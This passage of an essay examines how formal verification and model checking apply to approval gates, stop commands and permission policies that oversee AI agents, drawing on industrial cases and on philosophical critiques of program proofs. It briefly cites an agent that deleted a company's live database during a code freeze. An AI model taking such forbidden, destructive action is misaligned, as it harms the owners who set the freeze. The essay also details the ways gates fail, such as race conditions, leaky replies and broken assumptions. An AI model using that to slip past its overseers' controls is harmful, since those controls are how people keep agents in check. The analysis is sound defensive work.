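No unauthorised effect occurred in the 18 tasks with the gate in place. This outcome was guaranteed, because the gate and the program that judged the results applied the same rule. A test on LangChain is more informative, because Santos-Grueiro wrote its judging program separately from the gate. The models attempted 131 writes. The gate allowed all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

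#### Cost and assumptions

The checks take little time. Compared with a simpler authorisation program that used the same evidence, the gate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the typical admission check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete operation of about 50 milliseconds. Refusals can delay work more than the checks do. When sixteen workers tried to change the same item at once, at most one succeeded, because the first write changed the version that the other fifteen approvals named.

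The guarantee depends on assumptions that Santos-Grueiro lists. The policy must declare every fact relevant to authorisation. The services that issue approvals must be honest and never reuse an identifier. Every protected effect must pass through the sink, which must check and write in one atomic operation. The proofs do not cover the Python services in the experiments, recovery after a crash or changes to the policy itself. In one test, the component that looks up current facts wrongly reported that everything was in order. The gate's first check then passed in all three test systems, and every effect that went through was unauthorised.

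### When the agent asks for more permissions

A gate enforces whatever policy it has, and agents on long tasks often need the policy to change. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent in OpenShell can respond to a refusal by proposing a narrow change to its network permissions. A developer approves or rejects the proposal from outside the sandbox, and an approved change takes effect while the agent keeps running. The developer needs to know what the change would permit, and the agent's explanation is weak evidence of that.

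NVIDIA's policy prover answers this question with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, relates the approach to Amazon's earlier proofs about access policies for its cloud services. Let x stand for a possible action, described by the program that performs it, the destination, the method and so on. The basic query is whether

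∃x (New(x) ∧ ¬Limit(x))

is true, where New(x) means that the proposed policy allows x, and Limit(x) means that x lies within the boundary set by the operator. If no such x exists, the proposed permissions stay within the boundary for every action the model can describe. Otherwise the solver returns an example, such as a request to change a code repository's administrative settings.

For each proposed change, the prover looks for four kinds of new access:

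- access to the network addresses from which cloud machines hand out credentials;
- access to a service for which a credential is available, through a protocol that the supervisor cannot inspect;
- access with a credential to a destination that the program could not previously reach in that way;
- a new method, such as writing, at a destination where the program already had access with a credential.

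Any of these blocks automatic approval. A request to read a public file without a credential triggers none of them and can go ahead without a person's approval.

Testing could not give the same assurance. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar tool for policies written in its Common Expression Language, and warns that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and then fail on untested inputs. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, states two guarantees for its analyser for policies written in the Cedar language. If the analyser confirms a property, the property holds in all scenarios, and if it reports a failure, at least one scenario violates the property. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, partly because comparisons between Cedar policies are decidable (an algorithm can always settle them), as Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*.

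These proofs cover a policy at one moment, so they establish which actions it allows but not the order in which those actions may happen. People often care about that order. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. Raman presents policies about sequences of actions as future work for OpenShell. The prover also covers only the permissions it models. Developers of an experimental version had it withhold a verdict on policies with features it could not yet represent, which is safer than guessing but leaves those policies unproved.

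Most of the rules in those instruction files exist only as ordinary sentences, and Zhang and colleagues built a gate that starts from such sentences. A language model translates the task into structured permissions, a deterministic program turns these into a graph of data flows and prerequisites, and a solver checks the graph before each action that has an effect. The formal guarantee does not cover the first two steps, which produce the graph.

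On 225 cases that came with structured or labelled information, the gate made every decision correctly. On 576 tasks from two other collections, it blocked 497 of the 504 it should have blocked but allowed only 3 of the 72 it should have allowed. Zhang and colleagues designed the gate to block any task whose risk remains unclear after translation, even when the solver finds no violation. This strictness makes the gate nearly safe but also nearly useless for tasks like these, because it blocks almost all the acceptable ones.

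### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extend the argument from gates to AI as a whole in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). They argue that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements, because even a system far more intelligent than people cannot do what is mathematically or physically impossible. They add that people don't need to understand how an AI found a proof, because a short, trusted program can check it. They propose software that carries proofs of its own compliance, hardware that runs only such software, and research to extract the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as verifiable code.

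David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The worked example is a tiny instance, with the three-variable state machine as the world model, the requirement on deployments as the specification and TLC as the verifier. A world model for a requirement such as "the AI does not cause serious harm" would have to cover people, institutions and physical processes, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded work in this direction through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led.

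By late 2026, the part of this agenda that concerns ordinary software had advanced quickly. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon make such verification feasible was correct for conventional programs.

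These proofs cover conventional programs, though, not the behaviour of the models that wrote them. They also depend on requirements that specialists could already state precisely, such as that nobody without the key can read a message. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework needs an equally precise account of harm, and a model of the world in which it occurs. The claim for a verified gate is narrower and needs neither, because it covers only which actions the agent can take. It leaves whoever wrote the rules to judge the consequences of the actions they permit.

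## The case that model checking improves designs and does not certify systems

Many companies that use model checking claim less for it than defenders of verified gates do. Their engineers check a design to find its mistakes before anyone builds it, and they rely on other evidence for the code. On this view, a successful check of an oversight protocol is a good reason to build that design but does not prove that the finished gate works.

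Lamport's 2015 article *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* also presents specifications as aids to design. A system can depart from a good specification, as a house can from its blueprint, so someone still has to inspect the finished system.

### Amazon's early use of TLA+

In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), six Amazon engineers describe their company's use of TLA+ since 2011. They introduced it to colleagues as a way of "debugging designs". Engineers usually design the normal case first and then list what could go wrong, but they stop long before the rarest combinations of events. With TLA+, they first state what must go right. They then describe the design and the events around it, including network errors, crashes and operator actions, and the model checker TLC tries every combination.

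*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the article, lists results for six components. Some of the specifications are in PlusCal, a language that looks more like ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+.

| System | Component | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
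| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | 3 bugs, some needing runs of 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
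| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | 1 bug, and a verified optimisation |

Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication mechanism, first tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote informal proofs, which exposed several mistakes. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, ran on ten machines and found that the database could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest run that showed the error had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the error.

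If only two steps are possible at each point, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, sequences of 35 steps, so a test is unlikely to include the one that exposes a flaw. The model checker TLC avoids this problem because it examines each state only once, however many sequences lead to it.

Bogdan Munteanu, another of the engineers, started with a bug that his team had discovered only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC found a different run in which the repaired design still failed. Only a second, stronger fix passed. Repairs to an approval gate could go wrong in the same way. For example, adding a second check shortly before Commit shortens the period in which a revocation can be missed but does not eliminate it.

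### What the engineers could not check

When colleagues heard about TLA+, they usually asked the Amazon engineers using it how they knew that the code correctly implemented the verified design. Newcombe et al. answer that they do not know. They knew of no tool that could verify code against a specification, or generate the code from it, for systems as large as Amazon's.

They argue that the check still helps with the code. Coding mistakes are very unlikely to cancel out a design mistake, and programmers who faithfully implement a faulty design will probably believe that their code is correct. Writing a specification also improves their understanding and helps them find invariants to turn into assertions, which are conditions the program tests as it runs. In the worked example, programmers could assert just before each deployment that the grant is live and no stop is in force. The assertion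 would catch some coding mistakes, but not a revocation that arrives just after it.

The check can also miss faults in the design. TLC missed a liveness bug in the lock-free data structure listed in the table because the engineers had not set it to check liveness.

### From TLA+ to P

According to the 2015 article, engineers at every level of seniority learned TLA+ and got useful results within two to three weeks. Marc Brooker, who co-wrote that article, gave a less encouraging account with Desai in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025). As TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it. Brooker and Desai think this is because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know.

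AWS has been developing a language called P since 2019. In P, developers describe a system as state machines that send messages to one another, which is close to how Amazon's developers already think about their services. A model checker then explores the possible orders of events. Teams working on S3, DynamoDB and several other major products now use P.

The S3 team used P when it changed S3 so that a read that follows a completed write returns the new data. Previously, such a read could return out-of-date data for a while. The change required difficult work on the index that S3 uses to find files, and P helped the team remove several design bugs early. An approval service needs the same guarantee, because a gate that reads an old copy of an approval can miss its revocation.

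Model checking also helps engineers make systems faster. AWS engineers used P and TLA+ to model how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines. They found a way to cut the commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property. Without the model, they would have had more reason to keep the slower protocol they already trusted.

AWS uses other methods to check running code. One is PObserve, a form of trace validation that compares logs with the P specification. AWS has also proved properties of implementations at a few security boundaries, including the Cedar policy language and the Firecracker virtual machine software. Brooker and Desai consider proof worth the considerable effort it takes at boundaries such as authorisation. A gate for AI agents also performs authorisation, so Amazon's practice suggests that a team building one should not stop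 at checking the design.

### Metastable failures

Newcombe and colleagues had already described a kind of failure they could not predict with TLA+. A server pauses briefly, so requests to it time out. The clients resend them, and the extra load slows the server further. Brooker and Desai call such failures metastable. A temporary event pushes the system into a bad state, and the system does not recover until someone intervenes, for example by reducing the load below its normal level.

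Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Each client sends a request up to four times if no answer arrives in time. If the server pauses and every request then times out, it receives up to 320 requests a second and spends much of its time on requests that clients have already abandoned. While every client keeps retrying, the load falls below the server's capacity only if new requests drop below 25 a second, although the server handled 80 before the pause.

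A failure like this need not violate a safety property such as "no data is lost", and liveness properties can also hold because the system still makes progress. A deadline for every response would make slowness a safety violation, but Newcombe and colleagues considered such deadlines unrealistic. Their disks, networks and operating systems guarantee no response times, and customers can tolerate an occasional slow answer but not many over a long period. Whether slow answers will be that frequent is a statistical question.

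The same kind of overload could delay a stop command. If thousands of agents resend approval requests that have timed out, a stop command in the same queue might wait behind them for an hour. The requirement stop ⇝ halted still holds if the command eventually gets through. A separate channel for stop commands would avoid the queue, but the liveness check would pass with or without it.

AWS increasingly studies such behaviour by discrete-event simulation, in which a program plays out events with chosen delays and loads and measures the result. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used both model checking and simulation when it designed Courier, a message-queuing service. Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024), in *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing*, describe using TLC to check that Courier never loses a message and a simulation to estimate its speed as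 machines fail. As failures mounted in the simulation, speed repeatedly fell when the surviving machines in a group became overloaded, then recovered once the group failed and its traffic moved elsewhere. The engineers later disabled machines running the real software in a test environment and measured a very similar decline.

### Protection systems in Finnish nuclear plants

The closest industrial parallel to an agent's shutdown protocol is the instrumentation and control systems of nuclear power plants, which shut down the reactor or start safety equipment in response to measurements and operators' commands. These systems must act when needed and avoid spurious actuation, which means acting when there is no need. Closing the wrong valve, for instance, can make an accident harder to control.

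VTT, a state-owned research centre in Finland, has model-checked such systems since 2008, as Pakonen (2021) describes in *Model-checking I&C logics*. It has worked for both the nuclear regulator and the companies that own the plants. At the Loviisa plant, the results led to changes in the reactor trip system, which shuts down the reactor. For Hanhikivi 1, a plant that was still being planned, VTT checked early diagrams of the safety functions, while changes were still cheap.

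At the Olkiluoto 3 plant, VTT modelled the protection system together with the priority and actuator control system. *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the second system is between the main control systems and the equipment and determines which command has priority. Its position is much like that of a gate between an agent and its effects. A joint model matters because some faults appear only when systems interact. This was true of 8 of the 66 issues that VTT had confirmed by 2021.

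VTT's analysts work from diagrams of connected blocks, such as timers, memories and voting circuits. They rebuild each diagram for a model checker called NuSMV and translate the written requirements into formulas. NuSMV can handle some enormous models because it represents large sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing the states one by one, as TLC does. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) report a model with 8.85 × 10⁴⁵ reachable states, for which NuSMV needed less than two seconds per property on average.

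In *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, Pakonen (2021) sorts the 66 issues by their features, and an issue can have several.

| Feature | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious actuation | 22 | 33% |
| Exact timing of events | 21 | 32% |
| Ill-advised or badly timed human actions | 19 | 29% |
| Physically unlikely measurements | 14 | 21% |
| Handling of invalid signals | 6 | 9% |
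| Output frozen permanently | 5 | 8% |

The work has continued, and Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts the total for nuclear and rail projects at more than a hundred.

One of the 66 issues resembles the error in the gate with separate Check and Commit steps. A safety system had several redundant channels, and operators could inhibit one of them with a switch. The inhibited channel then sent a signal that prevented the others from being inhibited too, but the signal took one processing cycle to arrive. If operators turned several switches in the same cycle, which they were not supposed to do, all of those channels were inhibited. The requirement, □¬(inhibited₁ ∧ inhibited₂), is simple, and NuSMV found the violation in 1.9 seconds in a model with 118 blocks. Two supervisor programs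 that must never both be offline could have the same fault.

#### What the models left out

VTT checked whether the connections between blocks could cause unwanted behaviour. It did not check the blocks' source code or the compiled program, and in its customer projects it assumed that the hardware worked. The models also left out the reactor and the physical processes around it.

Leaving out the plant and assuming perfect hardware have opposite effects. Without a model of the plant, measurements can change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the checker covers sequences that could never occur. This may cause false alarms but does not hide faults. In one of Pakonen's examples, a safety function should start when a measurement falls below 10 and stop when it falls below 8. If the measurement drops from above 10 to below 8 within one processing cycle, the function never starts, but such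 a drop is physically very unlikely. By contrast, assuming perfect hardware excludes failures that can happen, so a design can pass the check and still fail when a component breaks.

The specification of the approval gate adds behaviours by leaving the agent free to act at any time, and removes others by assuming that Execute is atomic. A team reviewing a successful check should pay most attention to assumptions that remove behaviours.

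Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman later added hardware failures by letting a failed component send any value. In 13 models from real projects, this added little computing time and revealed no new design issues, though they did not repeat the full verification of the systems.

### Bugs found and bugs missed

Most of the Finnish designs had already gone through conventional testing and review, so VTT's results are good evidence that model checking finds faults that those methods miss. The results do not show how many faults model checking itself misses. VTT found 94% of the faults if the designs contained 70 in total, but only 10% if they contained 660. Operating experience gives little help in estimating the total, because safety software in nuclear plants rarely fails in service.

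A team could estimate how many faults it missed by having two people check the same design independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, of which m are the same, a standard estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. In one small case at Amazon, Chris Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff wrote very different specifications of the same algorithm, and both found the same critical bug. Newcombe and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefits do not depend much on who writes the specification. But one shared bug is too little data for an estimate, and any estimate would be too low if both people left out the same part of the system.

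Published accounts also come mostly from people for whom the method worked, because engineers who try a method and give up seldom write about it. All seven Amazon teams that had used TLA+ by 2015 found it valuable, but they were early adopters, and some of their members had taught themselves the language on evenings and weekends. Later users had difficulties, which suggests that these teams were not typical.

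The Finnish evidence is less vulnerable to this problem, although VTT is reporting on its own services and tools. The regulator commissioned some of the work, and for more than a decade every major Finnish nuclear project with digital control systems has used model checking. But VTT checked only selected functions, and in the Hanhikivi work it concentrated on the more complex ones, so its results do not give a fault rate for the remaining functions.

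The major DynamoDB outage of October 2025 shows how narrow a successful check can be. The published model-checking results for DynamoDB covered its replication and group membership, not the management of its DNS records, which tell other programs which network address to use. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS's finding that the root cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the order of events, in the software managing those records. Felipe (2025), writing on a mailing list for TLA+ users, blamed checking and then updating the records in separate steps instead of one atomic operation. The first version of the approval gate has the same error.

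Younas (2025) soon reproduced the race in a simplified model for another model checker, Spin. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) adapted that model to TLA+ with help from ChatGPT. Model checkers can evidently find this kind of error, but Younas acknowledges having the benefit of hindsight. Before an outage, engineers have to decide which of many components to model.

The TLA+ version would not have explained the whole outage either. Its author regards the race condition as only the trigger and points to deeper weaknesses and to research on metastable failures. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB's own errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than fourteen.

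### Confirming a counterexample

Defenders of the modest view can reply that they do not need to know how many faults model checking misses. A counterexample is a specific run of the model, so engineers can compare it with the real system and decide whether it exposes a fault. If it does, correcting that fault improves the design, even if others remain undiscovered.

When NuSMV returns a counterexample, VTT's analysts first look for a mistake in the model or the formula. They report a design issue only if close study of the design documents leaves no other explanation. A confirmed issue means that the design breaks a stated requirement in some scenario. The plant may not malfunction, because another system or the physics of the plant may prevent that scenario. VTT's assessments of the possible effects range from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function.

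Sometimes engineers confirm a counterexample and decide to accept it. Courier's first design passed TLC's check of 5,515,710 states. The real service turned out to be too slow for its cost, so Datadog added a component that puts messages in order, and the updated model failed the check. In the counterexample, the recipient asks for messages three times and gives up before the new component makes the message available. Parthiban and colleagues accepted this because the real component runs every three seconds and the message stays in storage in the meantime. They concluded that the requirement should count a stored message as safe.

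That requirement would also hold if a message stayed in storage forever. Similarly, an oversight protocol could meet the requirement that every stop command either has taken effect or is still waiting, even if no agent ever stopped. Teams that relax a requirement after a failed check should therefore keep a separate requirement that states what must eventually happen, along with the fairness assumption it needs.

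A successful check is harder to confirm than a failed one because it produces no run to examine. Breaking the specification on purpose, as in the worked example, tests only for errors that engineers have thought of. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman also warn that a mistaken formula can hold for a mistaken model, and the successful check then hides both mistakes.

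## The case that the important properties lie outside the protocol

A specification and a requirement can agree with each other while both are wrong about the world. Sceptics doubt the value of a successful check partly because they expect this to happen often. They also argue that many requirements cannot be written as formulas, either at all or in the chosen language, and that the worst harms from advanced AI may depend on physical events and meanings that no state machine represents.

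### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles. Officers doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of the warning program would have prevented the alarm.

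Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, explains this by separating the program, the model and the world. Designers start from a model, a simplified picture of the problem, and the one at Thule did not include the moon. They write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof relates the program to the specification, but it does not relate the model to the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

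His smallest example is a program that factors a number C. The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. A program can meet it by always returning 1 and C. If the designers rule out 1, the program can still meet the specification by returning −1 and −14 when C is 14.

Human operators make the problem worse because nobody can specify what they will do. Designers therefore specify the system relative to the operators' actions, which pushes them towards describing internal signals. They prove, for example, that the system raises the voltage on a certain line, when people wanted it to launch a missile only if an attack is real. The variable `grant` in the approval gate is one such internal signal.

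Smith's argument applies equally to simulations, which also rely on a model. Only real-world use tests the model itself, and he considers a proof "at best added insurance" compared with that experience. He was writing about a planned missile defence that nobody could ever try out. Teams that run agents, however, can test a stop command on the live system.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had attacked program verification on different grounds in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Program proofs, they argued, get no such scrutiny. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code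 and receives the message "VERIFIED" with 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will ever read.

They also pointed out that people's requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too. And they feared that belief in a proof would lead designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have errors.

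The journal printed the replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Lamport wrote that a program without a demonstration of why it is correct is only a conjecture, and that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is true. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, wrote that software is correct if the program satisfies its specification and the specification is what the users wanted, and conceded that only the first condition can be proved. To the objection that nobody reads verification proofs, Maurer answered that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet programmers trust the compiler.

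The seL4 kernel and the code behind the Signal protocol have both passed a verifier, so De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that no real-life program ever would. Nobody will read the Signal proofs in full, but people still have to read the specifications, so the specifications now need the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued. Model checking makes this easier because a team can argue over a five-step gate and a four-step counterexample at a whiteboard.

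In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues made a fairer demand, for objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. They had seen only testimonials from verifiers. Model checking has since met part of that demand in the Finnish nuclear reviews, where it found faults in designs that had already been tested and reviewed. The warning about Euclid still holds, since a team that stops monitoring its gate because TLC found no violation may end up less safe than before the check.

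### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that a deductive proof can cover an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience.

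Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems and is never conclusive. Ten verification researchers responded in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that he had attacked a straw man, since their field did not promise absolute guarantees about physical machines. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised them.

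Hoare wrote that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this sentence in a survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), but left out the words "in any given environment". When a reader complained, Barwise replied that the missing words do not settle the matter. "Environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and deduction applies only to the description. The claim that a gate is safe "provided that every effect passes through it" can be read in the same two ways.

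Barwise also reports a reply by William Bevier and two colleagues, who argued that the gap between a physical logic circuit and the function it is meant to compute is tiny, and that anyone who refuses to cross it must also give up physical science. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a shorter refutation. If a specification permits everything, any program on any machine provably meets it. Such a proof is therefore not "impossible", though it has no practical value.

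Barwise argued that all applied mathematics depends on how well a model fits the world, and that models of computers fit unusually well because people build computers to match them. But a computer system also has surroundings and users, and he thought that modelling the solar system was easy compared with modelling a user's beliefs and intentions. In an oversight protocol, engineers can model the gate well, but not the approver or the agent.

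Some defenders of verification came to hold a similar view. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on computing, that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

Fetzer and Smith are right that a proof cannot make anyone certain about a physical system. It can still be strong evidence. Suppose a proof shows that a requirement holds whenever the assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ are true of the deployed system. If the requirement fails, at least one assumption is false, so

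P(failure) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false).

Suppose the proof assumes only that Execute is atomic and that the agent has no other way to deploy. If a team puts the chance that the first assumption is false at 1% and the chance that the second is false at 3%, the chance of an unauthorised deployment is at most 4%. Without the proof there is no such limit, because a design error could cause an unauthorised deployment even if both assumptions were true. The weak point is the condition that the proof needs no other assumptions, because a team can overlook one, as happened at Thule, where nobody had thought to list the assumption that the radar would not pick up the moon.

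### Requirements that no single run can break

Wayne, who teaches TLA+ for a living, listed properties that the language cannot express. Many people had written, after Boris Cherny's post about TLA+ in September 2026, that formal methods would solve the problems of agent-written software for good, and Wayne called this nonsense. A TLA+ property must hold of each behaviour separately, so every violation has to show up in a single run. Several requirements that people might want from an approval gate can be violated in ways that no single run shows.

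One such property is that something must be possible. Suppose a team wants approvers to be able to change their minds after a revocation and let the deployment go ahead. A run in which nobody does so doesn't violate that requirement. The team can find out whether an event can ever happen by checking the claim that it never does, which should be false, as in the worked example. It is harder to check that the event remains possible from every state of a certain kind. Wayne's workaround, described in his newsletter, Computer Things, is to save the whole state space to disk and analyse it with graph software.

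The ten-state version of the gate is small enough to check by hand. Deployment is still possible from only two of the six idle states, those with no stop and a grant that is either live or not yet given. A revoked grant never becomes live again, so a revocation rules out deployment permanently, but the safety check passed without revealing this.

TLA+ properties also cover at most one step at a time, so they cannot directly express that adding a permission and then removing it leaves the agent with the permissions it had before. Wayne's workaround is to add a variable, as with wasApproved, but this one stores the whole history of states. Learn TLA+'s *Auxiliary Variables* calls the technique inelegant but workable. Storing the history also enlarges the search, because the checker must distinguish states that differ only in how the system reached them.

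#### Comparing two runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare one run of a system with another. Wayne's *Hyperproperties* (2024) describes a client whose system changed state under a looser condition when a flag was set. The client wanted to verify that the system changed state more readily with the flag than without it.

A gate's owner may want its strict mode never to allow an action that its normal mode would refuse. Making every rule stricter doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent has approval to publish a file but tries to edit it first. In normal mode, the gate allows the edit, which changes the file's version and voids the approval, so the gate then refuses publication. In strict mode, the gate refuses the edit, so the approval stays valid and the agent publishes the file. The fault appears only when someone compares the two runs.

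Information leaks have the same form. Suppose a gate replies "approval required" when an agent requests a confidential file, but "not found" when no such file exists. The agent can then learn which files exist without opening any. To rule this out, the gate's replies must not depend on the secret. For any two runs σ and τ, whatever the secret is in each,

requests(σ) = requests(τ) ⇒ replies(σ) = replies(τ).

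Engineers can check this by self-composition, which reduces a property of pairs of runs to a property of single runs (*A temporal logic of security*, 2013). They write a specification that contains two copies of the gate, give both the same requests but different secrets, and check the invariant □(reply₁ = reply₂). Each run of this specification contains two runs of the original gate. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extended the method to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all the security conditions of this kind that they had seen.

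Checking two copies of the gate together can square the number of states, so a gate with a million states could require searching a trillion. The result also covers only the gate. An agent that has already read the file can reveal its contents through the requests it chooses to make, and the check misses this leak because it gives both copies the same requests.

#### Averages and percentages

A team may want 95% of stop commands to take effect within five seconds. A single slow run doesn't show that the system misses this target, because that run could be an outlier. Wayne makes the same point about a server's average response time. Modeling two copies of the gate doesn't help, because TLA+ attaches no probabilities to steps. Teams have to simulate or measure such quantities, as AWS and Datadog do.

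With the workarounds, most of these limits mainly affect how much work a check takes and which tool suits it. The workarounds don't help with requirements that nobody can write as a formula in any language. Wayne's example is an app that recognises birds, which can't be proved correct without a formal definition of a bird.

### Harms that depend on the world

Most requirements for advanced AI are more like the bird example than the stop command. Dickson (2024) makes this case against proposals for guaranteed safe AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification derives guarantees from a complete set of rules and symbols, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even if they did, Dickson argues, a prover would also need accurate models and data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get.

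The gate's starting conditions are three values, all known exactly. But to prove that a software release will harm no customer, a team would need to describe the customers' machines, what the customers use the software for, and what they will do when it goes wrong. Dickson adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

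In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require proofs about biology. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because much of human DNA and RNA is not yet understood. He welcomes formally verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete.

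Defenders of guaranteed safety accept many of these points but draw a different conclusion. They expect attackers to become so much more capable that ordinary engineering will no longer be good enough, and they expect AI to do much of the mathematics. In early 2025 they also predicted that AI tools for translating informal requirements into formal ones would soon be widely available. The recent AI-written proofs about conventional software are a good answer to the objection that verification takes too much work, but they don't answer Dickson's objection well, because easier proofs do not supply the missing laws of biology or measure anyone's starting conditions.

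A better reply is that a safety proof needs only a model that covers everything that could happen, and a vague model can do this without predicting what will happen. VTT's analysts modeled every measurement in a nuclear plant as free to change arbitrarily, and the gate's specification lets the agent ask for anything at any time. But if the model allows a release to do anything once customers install it, the only gate that provably prevents harm is one that refuses every release. To permit the good releases and block the bad ones, the designers need the knowledge that Dickson says they lack.

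How much this matters depends on how an agent causes harm. Deleting SaaStr's live database during a freeze was harmful whatever the agent's reasons, and a gate could have recognised the command and blocked it. A release with a hidden flaw also reaches the gate, but it looks like any other release, so the rules can only refer it to a person, who may approve it. If an agent gives bad medical advice, the harm comes from what the reader does next, and the gate may have nothing to block.

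Let f be the share of expected harm that comes from actions the rules can identify as forbidden. A perfect gate that changes nothing else removes that share and leaves 1 − f. Designers can raise f by giving the agent less freedom. For example, an agent with no network access cannot send messages to outsiders, so nobody needs to judge whether those messages are harmful, but it also cannot answer customers' emails. The more an owner wants an agent to do work that calls for judgement, the more of the remaining risk lies in actions that the rules have to allow.

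## Does the running code still follow the specification?

Even when the rules can identify a forbidden action, a gate blocks it only if the code follows the specification. The model checker does not detect drift between the two, because it does not analyze the code.

### Testing in two directions

Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, explains the two usual tests in terms of sets. Spec is the set of behaviours the specification allows, and Code is the set the program can produce. The program refines the specification if Code ⊆ Spec. Engineers look for violations by trace validation, which checks that each logged run belongs to Spec. The opposite inclusion, Spec ⊆ Code, means the program can do everything the specification allows. To test it, engineers generate test cases from the specification. Each test drives the program along one allowed behaviour and fails if the program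 does something else.

Safety properties carry over to the program if Spec allows everything the program does. Testing that the program can follow every behaviour in Spec is therefore not enough for a gate, because a gate that grants every request would pass. Engineers must also test requests that the specification forbids. For the ten-state approval gate, they could put the program into each state and request a deployment, which should succeed in only one. These tests could still miss a fault if the program stores something that the specification leaves out, such as a cached approval, because the program might then behave differently depending on how it reached a state.

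### Trace validation step by step

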